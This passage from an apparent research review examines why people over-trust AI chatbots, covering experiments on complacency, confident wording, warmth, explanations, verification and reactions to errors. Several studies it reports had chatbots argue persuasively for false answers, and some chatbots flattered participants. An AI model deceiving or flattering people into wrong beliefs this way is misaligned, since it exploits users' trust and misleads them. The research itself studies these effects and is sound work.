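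Suppose a newcomer has heard so much praise that they start with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2. Their trust is .80 before they have asked for anything, and four good poems raise it only to .86. The same four poems raised the trust of the user who started with *a* = *b* = 1 from .50 to .83.

A newcomer to the chatbot might accept its references on the first day, before reading any of its poems. In that case, good poems would help keep trust high but would not have caused the over-trust. To find out how much the poems matter, researchers would have to offer the same references to two groups: people who had received good poems from the chatbot and people who had never used it.

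## Why do users miss many of the system's errors?

Guo and Yang's model suggests that unnoticed failures can keep a user's trust too high. The excess depends on how many failures the user notices.

Suppose a chatbot gets four references in ten right and its user notices a third of the false ones. Out of every ten references, the user notices two false ones and misses four, so eight seem correct. In general, if a system fails in a share *f* of its attempts and the user notices a share *d* of those failures, the system appears to succeed at a rate of 1 − *d* × *f*. More experience doesn't help, because each new batch of references contains the same share of unnoticed failures.

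The share that users notice in practice depends on whether they can recognise an error when they see one, and on whether they look.

### Five conversations with a chatbot

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can tell, without outside help, that a chatbot keeps giving them wrong answers. Participants first answered 30 tricky two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Students got only 49 percent of the questions right, no better than guessing. One question asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size.

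Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot for up to five minutes each and answered them again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

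Participants saw the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment and never saw it in the second. Both experiments ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned participants to see the correct answers or not. It ended with a question the participant had answered correctly and very confidently, so the chatbot was always wrong on that question. It also left out the chatbot that was right half the time.

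| Final question | Correct answers shown? | Switched after a chatbot that had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

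When people saw the correct answers, they relied much less on a chatbot that had been wrong, but without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it. The gap between 38 and 48 percent in the third experiment could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser.

Even with feedback, people were not fully cautious. Sixty-one percent of the unsure participants followed the chatbot, although as a group they later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. There were only two options, so anyone who had worked out that the chatbot was always wrong could have chosen the other answer.

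Participants without feedback resisted some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they accepted 81 percent of its true answers and 48 percent of its false ones. But after rejecting a false answer, they were no more sceptical of the chatbot in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. If so, feedback confirms the errors people suspected as well as revealing the ones they missed.

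### How far the result applies

The experiment was designed to make the chatbot's accuracy hard to judge. Each participant had originally got two of the first four questions they discussed right and two wrong. A chatbot that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with them twice and disagreed twice. Participants who judged the chatbot by their own beliefs could not tell the two apart.

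Jones and colleagues did this deliberately, because agreement is one clue people can use when nobody tells them the answer. In older studies with human advisers, people did learn to recognise good advice without feedback. Some of those studies asked for dates, and it is easy to spot a bad adviser who says the US Constitution was signed in 1450. A programmer whose code won't run, or a doctor who asks about a familiar disease, also has more ways to spot an error than these participants did. The result applies best to people who know little about the subject, but people often ask a chatbot for that very reason.

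A more serious limitation is that the chatbot was told to argue for an assigned answer. A chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake has no such instruction, so it may argue for the mistake less skilfully or drop it when the user objects. The percentages therefore measure how well people resist a chatbot that is told to persuade them, and everyday errors may be easier or harder to catch. They could be harder, for example, because many users have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

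Participants also earned nothing for correct answers and were not allowed to look anything up. All five conversations took place in one sitting, and no chatbot in ordinary use is wrong every time. None of this explains the effect of feedback in the third experiment, because the same chatbot argued under the same instructions whether or not people saw the correct answers.

### When people stop looking

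Most chatbot users, unlike these participants, can look things up. Research on older machines suggests that many will stop doing so.

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has worked reliably. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Participants in a flight simulation did some tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures.

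When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. This suggests that people become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reaches the same conclusion. It found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

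The review also covers automation bias, which leads people who use an imperfect decision aid to fail to act when it gives no warning, or to act on its wrong advice. For example, a student might submit a bibliography with mistakes because a chatbot found no problems in it, or cite a reference that the chatbot invented. According to the review, training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had also read a warning that their adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

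Like the people in the flight simulation, someone who asks a chatbot for references usually has another task to do, such as writing an essay. The people in the simulation could catch a failure by looking at the right part of a display, but a chatbot user has to search for the cited work somewhere else to catch a false reference.

The comparison with changing reliability is also imperfect. A chatbot's reliability varies a great deal from task to task, but this can keep users alert only if they notice it. Someone who sees good poems and plausible references may think the chatbot is good at both.

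The German psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt proposed a theory of "learned carelessness" to explain how people lose the habit of taking precautions. When someone skips a precaution several times, saving effort and coming to no harm, it begins to seem unnecessary, and they pay less attention to signs of danger. A cyclist who rides without lights for a month and has no accident may conclude that lights don't matter much, although that is weak evidence.

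The theory fits chatbots well, perhaps better than it fits cycling, because cyclists notice when they crash. A student who stops checking a chatbot's references may never learn that one was false if the teacher doesn't check it either. Having seen no errors, the student then seems to have good reason not to check.

### Wording and style

Some features of chatbots' answers, such as confident wording, make errors harder to recognise. People reasonably take confident wording as a sign that the speaker knows the answer.

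Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested three models from 2024 on almost 7,500 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include a phrase that expressed certainty or doubt, such as "I think it's". About 15 percent of the answers that GPT-4o worded most confidently were wrong, with rates from 11 percent in English to 18 percent in Mandarin. The figures for two smaller Llama models were 39 and 49 percent.

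Rathi and colleagues then showed bilingual people difficult geography questions, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants chose whether to rely on that answer or look up the question themselves. When the opening words expressed strong confidence, participants relied on the answer about 65 percent of the time.

The researchers estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying how often people relied on confident answers by how often those answers were wrong. For GPT-4o in English, these rates were 66.3 percent and 11.3 percent, which gives a risk of 7.5 percent. In Japanese the risk was 11.7 percent, because confident answers were wrong more often and people relied on them more often. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong confident answers as often as on right ones. That was true by design in this experiment, because nobody saw the answers themselves,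 but a reader who saw a whole answer might catch some mistakes.

Relying on GPT-4o's confident answers was reasonable, since about 85 percent of them were right, but the wording gave no clue to which ones were wrong. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, while the Llama models' confident and doubtful answers were about equally accurate. Leaving out the confident phrases would not solve this problem. Earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely even more on plain statements, and that models seldom express doubt unless prompted.

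An answer can also sound well sourced without giving a source. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied conversations that users of ChatGPT and other chatbots had shared. Of 368,644 answers that contained something to check, 31.9 percent appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent included a web address. The method for detecting these appeals was often wrong, and the saved conversations may have lost some links. Even after a rough correction for the detection errors, appeals to authority were about 16 times as common as web addresses.

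Human advisers seem to be worse at hiding errors. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to a person given the same instructions. In the last conversation, the human advisers persuaded 65 percent of participants when arguing for a true answer and 33 percent when arguing for a false one. GPT-5 persuaded 78 and 63 percent. The human advisers often knew little about the subject, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. The gap between true and false answers was larger for the human advisers, but that difference could be due to chance.

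### Warmth

A friendly manner can make people more inclined to agree with an answer, whatever its content. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer to each in view. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. About half the participants saw answers from a neutral chatbot. The others saw the same answers from a warm one, which added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further.

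When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm. The effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, but narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to increase agreement in general, which does harm when the answer is false. It had no detectable effect on whether participants checked the answers.

The evidence that this leads to more wrong answers is weaker. Participants who used the warm chatbot did not do detectably worse on the questions it got wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily pick another wrong one.

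Flattery may have a similar effect. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot was more likely to persuade a participant if its first message flattered them. They did not assign flattery at random, so the chatbots may partly have been responding to people who were already easy to persuade. Flattery is also not essential to persuasion. GPT-5 flattered people in 8 percent of comparable conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5, but still persuaded 90 percent of participants after four correct answers.

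### Explanations

An explanation should help users find errors by giving them reasoning to examine, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, investigated which effect is stronger when people can't easily work out the answer themselves.

They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an AI's answer, which was right for four of the problems and wrong for the other four. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

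- One group saw only the answer.
- One also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long text that it generates before answering.
- One saw a summary of that trace, similar to what many commercial chatbots display.
- One saw an explanation, written afterwards, that argued for the answer.
- One saw arguments both for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

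false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

People who saw arguments for the answer accepted 74 percent of the right answers and 58 percent of the wrong ones. Right and wrong answers were equally common, so false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 58 ÷ (74 + 58), or 43.9 percent.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
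|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

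More worryingly, people in four of the five groups accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even though they had money at stake and had been asked to look for mistakes.

Participants' opinions of the explanations are better evidence of persuasion. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers, but their judgements were correct only 56 percent of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and were correct 67 percent of the time. Feeling that they had understood the reasoning was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

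Knowing the subject helped much more. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution to a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80 percent of the time. Those who said they could not solve it were correct 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

### How often people check

Estimates of how often people check AI output vary widely because researchers measure different things. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people. Most used chatbots daily, and most were students, many of them in computing or engineering. In the survey, 67.3 percent agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it. More people said they always verify facts (68.0 percent) and numbers (51.6 percent) than creative ideas (36.6 percent).

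People may exaggerate how careful they are. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned or disputed 28.7 percent of the answers that contained something to check. This figure can't be compared directly with Pyae's, because a saved conversation does not show whether the user looked something up elsewhere. It also includes cases where users only asked the chatbot whether it was sure, which relies on the same system that may have made the mistake.

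How often users questioned the system's answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five answers to check, users questioned about 70 percent or more of them. These conversations were more common when users first asked for technical help or information than when they first asked for help with writing.

Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log the pages participants opened, rather than asking them what they did. A button beside the chatbot took participants to search results. Whether they consulted sources other than AI depended far more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 did so on all six questions and 63 on none.

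Participants were no more likely to check other sources when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, as one would expect if wrong answers looked no different from right ones. They also showed no sign of checking less as the task went on. Checking should decline if people develop learned carelessness, but six questions in about 20 minutes may be too few for that habit to form.

Checking did not always help, either. Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, whereas those who consulted more AI sources did somewhat better. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which web sources conflict or mislead. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, and a hurried search could seem to confirm that. Checking a reference is usually simpler,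 because the user mainly needs to find out whether the work exists.

### Does trust reduce checking?

Pyae found no relationship between how much people trusted a chatbot and how much they checked it. If over-trust explains why people miss errors, those who trust a chatbot more should check it less. Trust and double-checking correlated at .01, where 0 means no relationship, and the plausible range of −.15 to .17 rules out a strong link but not a weak one. After Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every question, the correlation became −.12, which could still be chance. The survey measured trust with one general statement and checking with another, so it may have missed a link that exists for particular tasks.

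Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open outside sources, whether or not those sources were AI. Because the study recorded behaviour, it deserves more weight than a survey of what people say they do.

But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so checking may have reduced trust rather than the reverse. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and people who checked were more likely to discover this and may have trusted chatbots less as a result. The questionnaire asked about chatbots in general, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. To find out whether trust reduces checking, researchers would have to measure trust before the task, or raise it in a randomly chosen group and see whether that group checks less.

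### The cost of checking

People may also skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88 percent of the statements in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Someone who checked them all would save little time by using a chatbot. Biswas and Lin draw on research that treats looking for evidence as a choice, in which people weigh the value of a check against the effort it takes and what is at stake.

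Suppose that looking up a reference takes three minutes and that missing a false one wastes 20 minutes of the user's time later. If one reference in ten is false, skipping the check wastes two minutes on average, so the user should skip it. If six in ten are false, skipping wastes 12 minutes on average, so the user should check. By the same reasoning, the user doesn't need to check a poem.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out that an operator who misses a failure has not necessarily been complacent. Someone with several instruments to watch should look least often at the most reliable one, and will therefore miss some of its failures even with the best possible plan. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than they should have.

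This explanation fits several findings. People say they check facts more than creative ideas, and participants in the flight simulation missed more failures when they had other work to do. Some experiments also gave participants little reason to check. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus 10 pence for each question, so the bonus equalled about half a minute's pay. A participant who expected a search to take longer than that had a sensible reason to skip it. Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct answers.

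However, the time needed to check does not replace over-trust as an explanation, because the decision to check also depends on how often the user expects the system to be wrong. Someone who has seen nine good poems in ten, and expects references to be equally good, will decide that a check isn't worth three minutes. If six references in ten are false, the user has reasoned correctly from a wrong estimate, and the over-trust lies in that estimate. A user who knows that six in ten are false, but skips the check because nobody will read the bibliography, does not over-trust the chatbot.

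These two users behave identically, so researchers cannot distinguish them by recording who checked. Before people decide whether to check an answer, researchers would have to ask them how likely they think it is to be wrong. Yazan and colleagues came close to this by asking people how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. People who thought a question was harder for it were more likely to consult sources other than AI. But they gave these ratings after answering, when a search might already have shown them that the chatbot was wrong.

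## What happens to trust when users do notice an error?

A student might look up a reference from a chatbot, find that no such paper exists, and then have to decide how much to trust the chatbot.

Two lines of research support opposite predictions about a student who notices that a chatbot has given a false reference. In Lewicki and colleagues' 1998 framework, a person with high trust and low distrust will ignore the error or consider it unimportant. Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, suggests that the student will stop using the chatbot, perhaps even for work it does well.

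### The support for each forecast

The first forecast, that trusting people discount errors, comes from theory. Lewicki and colleagues cite earlier research on people who have positive and negative feelings about the same partner. That research bears on their main idea, that trust and distrust can coexist, but it doesn't show that the forecast is right. Two decades later, Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) wrote in *Revisiting the foundations of organizational distrust* that work on distrust in organisations "lacks coherence". Scharowski and colleagues applied the forecast about errors to AI without testing it.

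People can lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, an effect that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, participants chose whether to stake a bonus on the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human. The model was the better choice, but participants who had seen its forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

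The two forecasts are not exact opposites, because Lewicki and colleagues are concerned with how much weight a person gives to bad news, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured a choice between two advisers. A student could think much less of the chatbot and still use it, because searching the library catalogue instead would take an evening.

### How a user can explain an error away

One way a trusting user could discount an error is through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Suppose the student searches for the missing paper and finds a real one by the same author with a similar title. A student who trusts the chatbot may conclude that it got a detail wrong, while a wary one may conclude that it made the reference up. Confirmation bias depends on some ambiguity, so it would do little to preserve trust in a chatbot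 that says the sky is brown.

The user may also accept that the chatbot was wrong but treat the error as an exception. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said that ChatGPT "can make mistakes like a human". Treating an error as an exception is often reasonable after a long run of successes, but it becomes a bias when errors are frequent. A student who has found ten false references among forty, and still regards each as a one-off, will be far too confident that the next reference is real.

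Users may also blame the prompt. A student who finds an invented paper in a chatbot's list of references may decide that the request was too vague, and blame the wording instead of the chatbot. Sometimes the wording is at fault, because a clearer request can produce a better answer. But a vague request doesn't excuse an invented paper, since anyone who asks for references is asking for real ones. If the student tries again and the second list looks better, the student may end up trusting the chatbot more than before.

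### Advice that got worse and then recovered

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied what people do when an AI adviser becomes unreliable for a while. They ran four experiments, two in a laboratory with 61 students in total and two online with 70 people. In one laboratory and one online experiment, participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated.

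Participants first judged 216 images alone. In a second session, they judged 216 images with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice actually came from a program that gave the right answer with a probability the researchers had set in advance. The session had nine blocks of 24 images, and participants rated their trust and distrust five times.

| Blocks | Chance that the advice was right | When participants rated their trust | Performance (d′) |
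|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 90% | After block 2 | 2.0 |
| 4–6 | 75%, then 60%, then 45% | After blocks 4 and 6 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 7–9 | 90% | After blocks 8 and 9 | 2.0 |

The measure of performance, d′ ("d-prime"), shows how well someone tells two kinds of image apart, regardless of any leaning toward one answer:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of real photographs that a person calls real, and *F* is the share of fakes they call real. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores 0, and someone with an *H* of 84 percent and an *F* of 16 percent scores about 2. Without advice, participants averaged 0.95, which corresponds to about 68 percent correct for someone who favors neither answer.

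Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When the advice contradicted their answer from the first session, they switched to it 74 percent of the time if it was right and 35 percent of the time if it was wrong.

After the bad blocks, performance returned to its earlier level as soon as the advice improved. This suggests that people used the advice much as before, whereas algorithm aversion would have led them to use it less. Performance did not rise above its earlier level, although Peters and Scharlau had expected it to, because people who had seen many errors should be better at rejecting them.

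### Did trust rise or fall?

The trust ratings are harder to interpret because the published accounts conflict on whether trust rose or fell. The article's abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, and a conference abstract, *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, has the same wording. The article's results and discussion report that trust fell and distrust rose.

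The change appeared in the third rating, which participants gave right after block 6, when more than half of the advice had just been wrong. A rise in trust at that point could not be relief that the AI had recovered, because the recovery had not yet begun. Participants would have had to trust the AI more because of its worst performance, or in spite of it.

A fall in trust is much more plausible, and the researchers later reported one. Peters again writes in his dissertation that trust decreased and distrust increased. TRR 318's *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an announcement from the research programme that funded the work, quotes him as saying that participants trusted the AI "less and less". Some doubt remains about whether trust fell, because the signs in the article's statistical tables, taken at face value, fit the abstract better than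 the discussion.

Any fall in trust came late. When quality first dropped, from 90 to 75 percent, participants received about six wrong answers in a block instead of two or three, but their trust did not detectably change. This is consistent with people treating errors as exceptions until there are too many. They may also have missed some errors, since the researchers did not directly test whether participants could recognise bad advice.

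Trust also did not recover in the last three blocks, although the advice was as good as at the start. Peters and Scharlau link this to the "asymmetry principle" that trust is easy to lose and hard to gain. But participants' ratings of how much they used the advice did return to their initial level.

It makes sense that people kept using advice they trusted less. Someone who gets 68 percent right alone can still benefit a lot from advice that is right 90 percent of the time. Participants also had no other adviser, whereas those in the work by Dietvorst and colleagues could choose a human. Peters and Scharlau suggest adding such a choice in future experiments.

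Still, people who trusted the AI more gained more from its right answers (r = .38) and lost more from its wrong ones (r = −.39).

### The instruction to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether warning people helps them cope better with errors. They told all participants that the AI had done very well in a test but could make mistakes. They encouraged half to use its advice. They advised the other half to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it, adding that some of its errors might be obvious to a human.

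The warning did not help. Compared with working alone, the cautioned group improved by 0.85 on d′ and the other group by 0.89. The abstract describes this as worse performance, but such a small difference is closer to no effect. Results also varied across the four experiments, with the cautioned group doing better with the shapes in the laboratory and worse with the same shapes online.

When the advice was right, the cautioned group improved by about 0.13 less than the other group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, it harmed the cautioned group slightly less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The warning therefore seems to have made people benefit less from good advice without clearly protecting them from bad advice. Visser and colleagues predicted this sort of trade-off for any remedy that only makes people trust less.

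One warning at the start may be too weak to outweigh the experience of 216 images. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which warnings worked better. People classified samples of cells, and the AI's recommendation was wrong for one kind of sample. In the first phase, warned and unwarned people misclassified these samples about equally often (32 and 35 percent). In the second phase, warned people misclassified 15 percent of them and unwarned people 24 percent.

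### What chatbot users report

None of the participants in these image experiments wrote a prompt or had used the AI for months. Ryser and colleagues surveyed people who had, using mostly open questions, in an online survey that ran from December 2024 to January 2025. They asked how hallucinations, plausible but false statements from a chatbot, had affected people's trust. Of the 187 respondents who used chatbots, 49 percent said their trust had not changed, 20 percent reported a minor fall and 31 percent a significant one.

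About half of these users reported unchanged trust, but many of them may not have seen an error. Only 68 percent of users said they had come across a hallucination, while 18 percent said they had not and 14 percent were unsure. Among those who had noticed one, the published percentages allow the share with unchanged trust to be anywhere from 25 to 72 percent. It would be 25 percent if everyone in the other two groups reported unchanged trust, and 72 percent if none of them did.

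Trust that stays the same after an error can still be appropriate. Someone who had low expectations from the start has no reason to revise them when the chatbot gets something wrong.

The 31 percent who reported a significant fall in trust are just as mixed. Some had grown more critical over time. Others seem to have lost their trust while filling in the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One of them, who had only just learned that such errors exist, reacted strongly to this single example, writing that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This person had presumably received false answers before without knowing it.

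Few respondents described giving up chatbots altogether. One went back to "normal 'googling'" for information, and another became "a bit suspicious" but used ChatGPT as much as ever. More often, people checked what a chatbot told them. Thirty-eight percent said they always did, and 51 percent said it depended on the situation. Neither forecast quite describes this response, in which users take the error seriously but keep using the chatbot.

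Ryser and colleagues conclude that trust "was not lost, but recalibrated". That is too generous to the 31 percent, and the survey couldn't establish calibration because it didn't measure how reliable the chatbot was at the tasks each person used it for.

### Serious errors and late errors

Two errors can have very different effects on the same user. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 participants an AI classifying 14 images each. Participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. The AI made either no mistakes or one, flagging a harmless image as dangerous. The mistake was either serious or mild, and it came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had rated the mistakes beforehand. Participants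 then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

Trust averaged 3.03 among people assigned to serious errors and 3.27 among those assigned to mild ones. As one participant put it, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last. When a mild error came last, trust was 3.35, so a late error didn't obviously lower trust unless it was serious.

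Participants forgave an early error more easily than a late one. One social media participant, whose AI got the first image wrong and the rest right, wrote that it had gone from a "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Guo and Yang's model can't explain the difference, because it doesn't account for the order of events. People may simply give more weight to what they saw last. They also rated their trust immediately after the final image, so there were no later successes to soften the impression of a late error. The effect might fade if the AI went on to do well.

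This result is some evidence against the claim that trusting people discount errors. The people who saw the error last had just watched the AI get thirteen images right, so they should have been the most trusting and the most forgiving, but they were the least forgiving when the error was serious. However, Freel and colleagues did not measure trust before the error, and thirteen images in a few minutes are a much shorter history than months of good poems.

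Some participants explained the error away by pointing to the AI's overall accuracy or playing down the consequences. Freel and colleagues found this especially in the social media role and suggest that people forgive more when less is at stake. The trust ratings only partly support this. Compared with no error, a serious error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 points in the social media role, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Each group had only about 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a real drop of half a point.

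### Early errors and hard cases

People's reported trust in an AI may not match how much they follow its advice. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested whether the order of errors affects what people do. In two experiments, a total of 713 participants looked at blurred pictures of people in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around each face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

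In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 pictures, and the AI's box was correct on 60 percent of them. For one group, the AI's accuracy rose from 40 percent in the first half to 80 percent in the second. For another, it fell from 80 to 40 percent, and for a third, it stayed at 60 percent.

The order in which people saw the AI's errors made no difference to reported trust, which averaged 3.06 to 3.13 on a seven-point scale in all three groups. It made a small difference to behaviour, but only when the face was hard to find. When the AI's box was wrong on a hard picture, the final boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped with it by 19 percent on average, compared with 24 percent in the other two groups. Half of the wrong boxes covered part of the face, so even a perfect participant would have scored about 12.5 percent. On easy pictures, people rejected wrong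 boxes almost completely, whatever the order.

The AI's record therefore mattered only for the hard pictures, where people could not easily see the answer themselves. References are similarly hard to judge at a glance. Pesenti and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which the order of the AI's successes and failures had larger effects. People who saw the AI succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it. A user who first gets excellent poems from a chatbot resembles the people who saw early successes.

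In their second experiment, Pesenti and colleagues gave each group a first session in which the AI was right 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time. They then announced that they had updated the AI, which was right 60 percent of the time for everyone in the second session. In that session, the groups agreed with the AI about equally often and reported about the same trust. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update. If so, the announcement of a new model could lead users to disregard what they had learned from a chatbot's mistakes. But the 40 pictures in the second session could also have outweighed the AI's earlier record without any reset, and the experiment had no group that continued without an announcement.

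Early errors reduced reliance slightly in this study, whereas late errors reduced trust in the study by Freel and colleagues. Both results can be true, because the first concerns what people did when there were many small errors, and the second concerns how they felt just after a single serious one. The robot experiments that Freel and colleagues review also had mixed results on the timing of errors.

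### When each forecast holds

People seem to forgive errors that are rare, mild or ambiguous. That forgiveness is often justified, so it is weak evidence for the bias that Lewicki and colleagues describe. To demonstrate the bias, researchers would have to show that highly trusting people lose less trust after an error than their experience justifies, and none of these studies did so.

Trust falls when errors become frequent, when one is serious, or when someone confirms that the AI was wrong. Even then, people may keep using it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, most of the unsure participants still followed a chatbot they had seen proved wrong every time. Freel and colleagues cite an older study in which people kept relying on an automatic engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

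Avoidance, the stronger claim of algorithm aversion, probably depends on having an alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues offered their participants a human forecaster, and the survey respondent who gave up on ChatGPT for information had Google. The student with the false reference could easily stop asking the chatbot for references and use a library database, but has no such substitute for poems on demand.

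## Does trust earned on one task carry over to another?

It isn't obvious that chatbot users carry trust over from one task to another. Someone might trust a chatbot's references because its poems were good, but people can also trust a spouse with the children and not with the sports car.

Guo and Yang's model has only one record for all tasks. A small extension of the model shows how much it matters whether people keep one record for a chatbot or a separate one for each task.

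### One record or two

Suppose a user gets 40 good poems from a chatbot, then asks it for scientific literature three times and finds that the references are false each time. As before, *a* counts successes, *b* counts failures, both start at 1, and trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If the user keeps one record for both tasks, *a* is 41 and *b* is 4, so trust in the chatbot is 41/45, or .91. If the user keeps a separate record for each, trust in its poems is 41/42, or .98, and trust in its literature searches is 1/5, or .20.

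The user who keeps one record for all tasks has counted every failure in full, yet still gives the next literature search a 90% chance of success. Every search so far has failed, but the estimate is high because the same record includes many successful poems.

Many people probably fall between these extremes and treat a good poem as weak evidence about references. Let *w* be the weight they give each poem, from 0 (a poem is irrelevant) to 1 (a poem is as informative as a literature search). Their trust in literature searches is (1 + 40*w*)/(2 + 40*w*) before the first search and (1 + 40*w*)/(5 + 40*w*) after three failures.

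| Weight of a poem (*w*) | Trust before the first search | Trust after three failed searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .20 |
| .1 | .83 | .56 |
| .25 | .92 | .73 |
| 1 | .98 | .91 |

If a user gives each good poem a tenth of the weight of a successful search, 40 good poems count as much as four successful searches. The user could therefore believe that good poems are very weak evidence of good references and still trust the references a good deal.

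Some carry-over is reasonable. A chatbot that writes 40 good poems can evidently understand a request and produce fluent English, and it needs both abilities to find literature. The right weight depends on how strongly the two skills are correlated in real chatbots, which users have little way of knowing. A sensible user would also lower the weight after seeing the chatbot succeed at one task and fail at the other. This model keeps the weight fixed.

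### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) report the largest study of how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. They call the rule people follow in making these predictions the "human generalization function".

This rule matters because people choose what to ask. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, measures a model on questions that its designers picked. In ordinary use, people give a model the questions they think it can answer. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

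performance in use = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

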